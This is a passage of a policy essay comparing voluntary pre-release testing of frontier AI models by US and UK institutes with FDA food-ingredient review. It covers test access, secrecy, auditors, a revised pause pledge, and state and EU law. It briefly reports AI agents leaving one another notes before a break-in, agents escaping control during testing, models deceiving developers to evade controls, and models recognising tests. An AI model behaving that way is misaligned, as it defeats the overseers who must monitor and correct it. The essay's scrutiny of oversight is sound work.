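Two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gave a fuller explanation. It described a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week that Mythos 5.1 came out. American testers may have finished with Astra by then, or the policy may have been applied less consistently than the official suggested.

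On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly cited reports that UK AISI would not get access to the new models. Neither company publicly explained its decision. Politico still described the request as current on 24 September, two days after the launches. If the request still applied to these models, either the Americans had not finished testing them before launch, or they had finished and Britain was still waiting.

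The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In November the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

These cases differ from self-certification in food, where the company itself decides whether to notify the FDA. Here, one government asked companies to stay away from another government's testers. But the companies could comply so easily only because they had no duty to give Britain anything.

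Testers have also had access but been unable to finish testing before release. CAISI found the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent only after the product was on sale, and the two institutes' 2024 results were preliminary because they had limited time.

### How narrow terms weaken a result

At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible. Nolan contrasts these with early checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training.

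Testing a nearly finished model gives results that are more likely to apply to the product people will use. Testers can also examine the final safeguards, which may not exist when a checkpoint is saved. But the developer has little time to respond, and it may already have set a launch date and promised the model to customers. In a few weeks it can adjust filters, train the model to refuse more requests or vet users more strictly. Removing an ability that the model acquired over months of training is much harder.

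SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI could correct in a week, because the problem was the model's willingness to answer, which further training could change. UK AISI's attacks on its simulated network ended four days before the same model's release. If the attacks had revealed an ability OpenAI did not expect, the company could have tightened access in those four days, but retraining would almost certainly have delayed the release.

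Testing a checkpoint gives the developer more time to act, but it is better for finding dangerous abilities than for showing that the finished model is safe. The model can gain abilities in the rest of its training, so a reassuring result may not last. A dangerous ability found early will usually remain, because further training rarely removes one unless the developer tries to.

SecureBio's work also shows that test results can depend heavily on the version tested, since its first result would have been badly wrong for the corrected model. That model had improved, but a developer could weaken a model's safeguards just as quickly by training it to refuse fewer harmless requests. Readers of the institutes' report on o1 can't rule out a change of this kind.

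Developers also keep changing models after release. They train them further, connect them to new tools and find better ways of using them. Any of these changes can add capabilities. Anthropic's policy used to account for this. From October 2024 it called for a comprehensive new assessment after six months of such improvements, even without a much larger training run. The interval had previously been three months. When it made that change, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

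Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has announced a rule requiring developers to report significant updates. Impossible Foods, by contrast, sent the FDA a new notice when it wanted to put its protein in other foods.

### Leaving a test early

No terms announced by governments or developers would stop a developer from ending a test after bad early results, or require anyone to record that it had. The agreements themselves may be stricter. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a government spokesperson said in May that CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Those memoranda could include a notice period or a duty to explain an exit, but their text is not public.

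No developer is known to have left a government test because of what the testers were finding. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because outsiders would be unlikely to notice. Suppose a developer gave CAISI a model on 1 March, heard on 8 March that the early results were alarming, ended the test the next day and released the model in April. CAISI would know what had happened, but the public would see an ordinary launch, and the developer could truthfully say that the government had tested the model before release. No announced rule sets a minimum length for a test, so outsiders could not tell a test that the developer had cut short from one planned to last a week.

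If a developer's safety report doesn't mention a government tester, readers can't tell whether the developer skipped the test, abandoned it or left out the results, as OpenAI did with the institutes' findings on o1. The testers could disclose this themselves, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, did acknowledge that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1. But a tester that publicly embarrasses a developer still needs that developer's consent to test its next model. The FDA, by contrast, can make a GRAS withdrawal public without the company's goodwill.

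AI developers currently have less reason to leave than food companies, which can avoid an insufficient-basis letter by withdrawing. CAISI and UK AISI don't formally rule on whether a model is safe enough to release, so a developer that finishes testing gets free expert advice and may face no public criticism. This may well make early exits rare. If governments began publishing a pass or fail for each model, developers with weak results would have the same motive to withdraw as food companies, and a rule on recording exits would matter much more.

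### Anthropic's promise to pause

Even a completed test affects a release only if the developer acts on the results, so the developer's own promises about dangerous models matter too. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set levels of protection that rose with its models' capabilities. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

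On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. The new policy describes what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low, but says the company can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could double the pace of AI progress compared with 2018–2024.

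- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay as needed to match their protections.

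Anthropic has not promised to delay in the case between these two, a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. Competitive pressure to release would probably be strongest in such a race.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because its danger thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety and that the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. In the new policy, it adds that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

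The last argument is serious, but it also applied in 2023. Anthropic hoped then that governments would be coordinating by the time its models reached the highest levels, and in 2026 it concluded that this was not happening. Revising the promise before reaching those levels was more honest than keeping a promise it expected to break, but anyone who had relied on Anthropic to stop lost that assurance before the hardest cases arose.

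Anthropic can change the policy again. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The policy had gone through eight versions by the end of May 2026. The April version clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, which is a much weaker assurance than a commitment to pause.

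The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed, so outsiders could see any promise it dropped. They can't see what changed in CAISI's testing agreement with Anthropic, because the two renegotiated it that spring without publishing the old text or the new one.

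## Who sees the results of AI tests, and how independent are the testers?

CAISI keeps both its agreements and its results private. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on the models it reviews while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

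The pause has outlasted the main deadline in the order. The White House announced in early August that the voluntary framework was finished, and that month members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI was still not publishing its research on 8 November, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Officials may think they are still carrying out the order, since they have not announced when companies will start using the framework.

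At least one of CAISI's later findings is public, because UK AISI lists the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 among its published work. That result was easy to release, since it showed a Chinese open-weight model trailing the leading American ones.

### What secrecy protects

The instruction to CAISI came as concern grew that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker might learn from a detailed test report which tasks such a model does well and how the testers got past its refusals. If the testers drew on classified knowledge, even their choice of questions could reveal some of it.

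These are good reasons to hold back details, though often only until the developer has fixed a flaw. CAISI and OpenAI described the attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025, after OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities. The reasons are much weaker for concealing that a test took place, which version the testers had, or whether the developer acted on their findings. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning, for example, that CAISI spent two weeks testing a model in March.

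Secrecy also keeps useful information from defenders. A hospital deciding how urgently to update its computers would want to know whether a new model can take over a well-secured network. Without published results, nobody outside the government can check whether it treats models according to the danger they pose. When the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, outsiders could not tell whether a test result justified the request.

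Rivalry within the government may also have played a part. The Journal's sources said some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The newspaper called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least one AI company, OpenAI, had called for a stronger CAISI a week before news of the pause.

### The unpublished framework

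The security argument is harder to apply to the framework, which sets out how developers and the government are to deal with each other. The executive order classifies the tests of cyber capability and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. In an explanation quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, a White House official asserted a right to withhold the document but gave no reason for doing so, saying that although some things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

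One reason to withhold the framework could be that it is supposed to cover how the government protects a developer's model from theft, and those details could help a thief. But the White House could remove those passages and publish the rest.

Only companies that take part will see the details of the White House's AI framework, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, so the companies under review helped shape rules that the public can't read. If the framework called for 30 days of access and a developer gave only two, outsiders couldn't tell that the developer had fallen short.

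It was also unclear in August whether any allied government could count as a "trusted partner" with early access to models, and Britain did not respond when Axios asked. In September, the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished.

The GRAS system allows a different kind of secrecy. A company can hide its conclusion that an ingredient is safe, but the rules it must follow are public, so a critic can at least argue that a company has broken them. The FDA also took comments on the rules before making them final.

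### What Britain and the FDA publish

UK AISI publishes a good deal, including findings that developers can't have welcomed, such as those on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks and Mythos 5's behaviour after the July incident.

But UK AISI chooses what to publish and has no public list of every model it has tested, so readers can learn a lot about a few tests and nothing about the rest. The letters in the FDA's inventory are short, but the inventory lists every notice the agency has filed, whatever the outcome. Readers can use it to calculate that companies withdrew 19% of the notices no longer pending, but nobody can work out how often developers ended British or American tests early.

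| What an outsider can learn | FDA, on GRAS notices | CAISI, since June 2026 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which products went to review | Every notice the FDA filed | No list | Those in its published work |
| The result | A letter for each completed review | Generally not public | Scores and findings for selected models |
| The evidence | The notice, minus exempt material | Generally not public | Methods, in selected reports |
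| Reviews that ended early | Listed, with a letter | Not public | No list |
| Products that skipped review | Not listed | No list | No list, though its director has confirmed one case |

The last row is a weakness all three share.

Car safety is a more demanding comparison than food. ABC News points to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose staff crash cars into walls, analyse the results and share the data with the public. Rivals and customers can see how a car performed even if the carmaker dislikes the result.

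### White House control of CAISI

The White House has also become more closely involved with the testers. On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials from the Commerce Department to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A senior Commerce official said the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

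The Associated Press gave a less definite account in November. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be a milder form of the October plan or an interim step towards it. CAISI is still formally part of Commerce.

The official explanation, which a White House official gave to The Information, is that problems in working with Commerce showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Its statement said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force (the administration's AI task force), had asked his science advisers for a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

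Coordination is a benefit because a finding that a model can break into hardened networks is more useful if it quickly reaches someone who can warn the power companies. Some people also told the Associated Press that a place near the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, but neither report describes a case of this. The arrangement would put the testers under the two offices whose concerns reportedly led the government to ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Cairncross's office had also asked developers to hold models back from UK AISI, and he helped to stop CAISI's public reports. Pressure could push results in either direction, because an official who has already restricted a model would benefit from a test that justifies the decision, while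 one who has praised the industry's self-restraint would benefit from a reassuring test.

CAISI was never independent of politics. It is part of the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, and in April the government replaced its new director, Collin Burns, within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, attributed the decision to the Commerce Department, while Transformer attributed it to the White House.

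The FDA is also part of the executive branch, and its proposal to make notices compulsory began with a direction from the health secretary. But when it decides on an ingredient, it publishes a letter explaining why, and toxicologists can compare its reasons with the company's notice. If a political appointee softened a CAISI finding, there would be no published version to compare it with. The pause in reports therefore makes the change in supervision more worrying.

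### The September accord

The administration has also asked companies to arrange their own scrutiny. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to:

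1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These are to cover areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
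4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The accord has no legal force. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

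There were no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the companies. (The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.) The resulting timetable appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to |
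|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor, set up its own model-safety team, and announce how and when it will put internal controls in place |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because by New Year's Day each company either will or won't have an auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board committees may well meet in January before they have an audit to read. The auditors will also be in place up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. They might be able to influence those standards, or they might start with nothing to measure against.

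*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies face no penalty for missing a deadline and will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

### Auditors that companies hire for themselves

Under the accord, each company finds its own auditor and presumably pays it. Food companies choose their GRAS panels the same way, and the 2013 study of those panels found that the same few people served on them repeatedly. The market for AI audits could be even narrower. With only six signatories, an auditor that worked for two of them would have a third of the market and would take a large risk by upsetting either.

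The auditor's job is also limited to assessing whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A firm that planned to check one in a thousand of its agents' actions, and did so reliably, could pass. A GRAS panel at least has to apply a standard that its client did not write. In December, the White House described the auditor's job more broadly, as monitoring "model safety", but did not define that term.

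None of the four commitments specifies what the auditor may see, though the value of an audit could depend on it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents left one another notes in a repository. An auditor with access to that repository might have noticed the notes in May, while one that only read the company's policies and interviewed its managers would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

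The accord also does not commit anyone to publish the results. The auditor reports to the board committee. The signatories say the arrangement will give the public confidence in their technology, but unless the results are published, the public would know only that an audit took place. The accord does not require the companies to show their audits to CAISI either. By contrast, when a company sends the FDA a GRAS notice, government scientists can at least weigh its panel's opinion.

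Some of the loudest complaints come from auditors. Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, calls the absence of checks on auditors a "giant loophole" (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). An auditor at a competing firm, A-LIGN, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Both firms would gain from rules that favoured established auditors, but their worry is sound, because a company that wants only a certificate has an incentive to hire the least demanding auditor.

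Listed companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, as defenders of the accord can point out. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* draws this comparison and expects AI auditors to work much as accounting firms do. But US law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the firms that audit them. The accord has no equivalent of either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of AI companies' safety and security practices, and concludes that there is not yet a reliable way to verify the companies' claims independently. According to a summary of the paper, its recommendations include accreditation for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board.

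Finding suitable auditors may be difficult even with good rules. Established audit firms know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, but few have tested whether a frontier model can deceive its overseers. Specialist evaluators know the models better, and critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe (Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Such ties are worth disclosing. They are a different problem from depending on the company for income, though, and would more plausibly bias an evaluator towards alarm than towards leniency. Both kinds of auditor also face the difficulty that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

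### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also needs people inside the company to be willing to talk to it. On 9 October 2026, ten days after signing the accord, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke company policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

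The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share something the company told him to withhold, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. An outsider would need to see what Korbak sent to METR and what OpenAI's policy allowed him to send to judge between the two accounts.

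Even if OpenAI was right about the policy, its remaining staff have reason to be more careful with evaluators. An employee who notices something alarming in a model's logs, and isn't sure whether he is allowed to tell METR, now knows he could be fired for guessing wrong. The FDA relies less on employees taking that risk, because a company that submits a GRAS notice has already agreed in writing to open its data to the agency. A toxicologist who answers a reviewer's question is doing what the company promised.

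## Where does the comparison between food ingredients and AI models fail?

Food law forbids a company to sell an ingredient that is neither approved nor GRAS. A company that skips the voluntary notice still breaks the law if it wrongly concludes that its ingredient is GRAS. US federal law has no matching rule for AI, so a developer that releases a frontier model without showing it to CAISI has broken no federal rule about testing, even if the model later proves dangerous.

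The prohibition also puts the burden of proof on the company when nobody knows whether a product is safe. The FDA could declare tara flour unlawful because it lacked adequate safety evidence, without showing that it had made anyone ill. To act against an AI model, a government usually has to show more, for instance that the developer misled people or broke its own published rules. The export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an exception, but it relied on national security powers that have little to do with testing.

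Voluntary GRAS notices are also meant for the best-understood ingredients, because Congress wrote the exemption so that nobody would have to petition for approval of substances like vinegar. Executive Order 14409 instead offers voluntary review for the models with the most dangerous cyber capabilities. No frontier model could meet the GRAS standard, since much of the evidence is private and experts disagree about the risks. If food law applied, a frontier model would be an additive and would need approval. That doesn't prove approval would be wise for AI, but it makes GRAS a poor precedent for leaving the most capable models to voluntary testing.

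### State laws that enforce a developer's own promises

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

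That last item would make it harder to leave government testers out of a safety report, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024. But a developer could comply by reporting truthfully that no outsider had tested the model. The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If one of CAISI's unpublished agreements counted as such a contract and required secrecy about a test, the developer might be able to leave that test out of its report.

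SB 53 gives California no power to block a release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident or doesn't follow its own framework. A developer that skips the thorough testing it promised could therefore be liable, but this is less likely for a developer that promised little. Even for the smallest company in this group, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

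The law does cover models that are used only inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are confidential.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in apparently caused neither kind of harm, so OpenAI would have had to report it only under a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

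SB 53 also protects employees who assess serious risks when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger. This provision does not list private evaluators, so an employee in Tomek Korbak's position would have firmer protection under it for telling CAISI about such a danger than for telling METR.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same size thresholds as California's law and similar publication duties. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the main differences. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further reporting rules. The office could perhaps require developers to disclose government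 tests that ended early, without the need for a new statute.

New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state opened its registration portal in November, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed successor would go further by requiring audits by state-licensed auditors. Illinois has a frontier AI law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

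These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. States have continued to legislate on AI since the order.

### The European Union's power to recall a model

The powers in the EU AI Act come closest to the FDA's. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

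These duties began to apply in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

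In food-law terms, the EU AI Act combines compulsory notification with regulatory action after a model is on the market. Developers do not need the Commission's permission before selling a model, and the Act does not require a government laboratory to test every model. It covers only models on the EU market, so it would probably not cover a release restricted to American organisations, like that of Mythos 5.1.

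### The FTC's inquiry and California's lawsuit

American officials have used general consumer law where no law on AI testing applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on 14 October 2026. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days later.

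Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel answers, but its powers are better suited to false claims about testing than to missing tests. A developer that advertised a model as government-tested after letting CAISI see it for two days might be deceiving customers. The FTC would have weaker grounds to act against a developer that skipped the test and claimed nothing, unless the model injured consumers in a way the agency could call unfair.

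The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

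The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The other remedies matter more. California is also asking the court to order OpenAI to surrender profits and change its practices. Four days earlier, advocacy groups had asked the same court for an injunction against five AI companies, including OpenAI, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

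If California wins, developers will know that careless testing can be unlawful even where no AI statute forbids it. That would partly substitute for the prohibition in food law, but slowly, because the state has to prove its case after the event. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages, so an agency with the legal power to demand information may not get it quickly.

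The table compares what each law could do about a model that nobody outside the company had tested well.

| Law | Can officials require access for a test? | Can they block or recall the model? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US food law, for comparison | No duty to submit a GRAS notice | Yes, by seizure or injunction | An ingredient without adequate evidence of safety is unlawful |
| SB 53 | No | No | Penalties for broken frameworks, missing documents or false statements |
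| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Similar penalties, higher for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Fines, required safeguards or recall |
| FTC's consumer protection powers | No general power to test | Possibly, through a later order | Action against unfair or deceptive practices |
| California consumer and nuisance law | No general power to test | Possibly, through a court order | Changed practices, penalties and surrendered profits |

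### A few developers whose products keep changing

The FDA deals with roughly 1,700 ingredient companies, counting the 673 that have notified it and the 1,028 it estimates never do. CAISI has announced agreements with five AI developers. Having so few developers makes voluntary review easier, because officials can name everyone they expect to hear from and can usually see when one of them releases a model. Auditors could also use the companies' announcements to list releases, although the list would miss models used only internally.

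Frontier AI developers are also so few that each has leverage over CAISI. If one stopped participating in testing, CAISI would lose access to a large share of frontier models, whereas the FDA would lose little if one ingredient maker stopped sending notices.

A model is harder to review than an ingredient because developers keep retraining it and giving it new tools after it has been tested. Food can vary too, and one bad batch may explain the tara flour illnesses, but a protein made by a stable process does not gain new abilities. SB 53 requires a new report after a substantial modification, but leaves the developer to describe in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

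### Younger tests, with less margin for error

Toxicologists can allow for what they don't know by using large doses, as in Impossible Foods' rat studies. The closest AI testers can come is to give a model more time, more computing power and better tools than an attacker is likely to have. But they haven't agreed on how large that margin should be, and attackers' resources grow as computing gets cheaper. Some models also show signs of recognising tests, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

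Testing an AI model can also cause harm. A rat study of a food ingredient endangers only the rats, while UK AISI's July exercise with Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations. A thorough test with safeguards off therefore needs strong containment, and a developer might reasonably refuse a tester that could not provide it.

These differences make voluntary review harder, but they are also the best reason to keep its methods flexible. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring developers to submit their models to whichever tests are current.

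### Faster harm, often to people who are not customers

If an ingredient causes harm over decades, selling it for nine months during an FDA review adds little to that harm. GPT-6.2 Astra took over UK AISI's hardest simulated network in hours. A review that finishes after release may come too late to prevent harm from abilities like that, particularly if the model is open-weight.

Harm that appears quickly is at least easier to notice. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the July attack within days. Similarly, hundreds of people suddenly fell ill after eating Daily Harvest's crumbles, which exposed the problem. But a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital has no reason to reveal which one, so the developer may never learn that its model was used.

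A hospital hacked with the help of an AI model may not be the developer's customer, which weakens the main force behind GRAS notices. Food makers ask their suppliers for FDA letters because they don't want to poison the people who buy their products. A company buying an AI model wants it to work well and not harm the company, but has less reason to care whether strangers can misuse it. Some buyers will want the hacking skills that worry testers. Voluntary AI review therefore can't rely on customer demand as much as the GRAS system does.

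Safety evidence is also harder to share for AI models than for food ingredients, because a detailed AI test report could help an attacker, whereas a published rat study is of little use to a poisoner. Government testers with secure facilities are therefore more valuable in AI than in food, but the public has to take more of their work on trust.

### When the government is also a customer

The US government buys AI models, wants them for its armed forces and has shown that it will punish a developer over the terms of use, whereas the FDA does not depend on the ingredients it reviews.

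Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

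The Pentagon relied on two legal designations, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see continued integration of Claude as a national security risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal powers, but they give developers conflicting signals about how safely they can refuse the government's terms.

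On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That is the losing side's description of the ruling, and the majority may have meant something narrower.

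The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and there is no public evidence that the government used the designation to get a model for testing. But a developer's agreement with CAISI becomes less voluntary as its federal business grows.

Such pressure probably increases participation, but it may make developers less open. A developer might worry that a frank answer to a CAISI tester will reach officials elsewhere in government who decide on contracts or export controls. It could then take part but volunteer as little information as possible.

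The penalty is also poorly matched to safety testing. The FDA can act against an ingredient because nobody has shown it to be safe, and the company can respond with better toxicology data. A supply-chain designation can follow a disagreement about weapons or surveillance, which better test results would not resolve. A developer on good terms with the Pentagon could give CAISI an outdated version of a model and face no penalty under the announced terms.

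### Which lessons carry over

Despite these differences, the lesson about withdrawals still applies to AI. Any company that can quietly leave a review has a reason to do so when the review is going badly. Recording the withdrawal doesn't require a mature science of testing, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from the record. The concern about companies choosing their own judges also applies, and it is more serious for AI because fewer outsiders can see the evidence and check the judgement.

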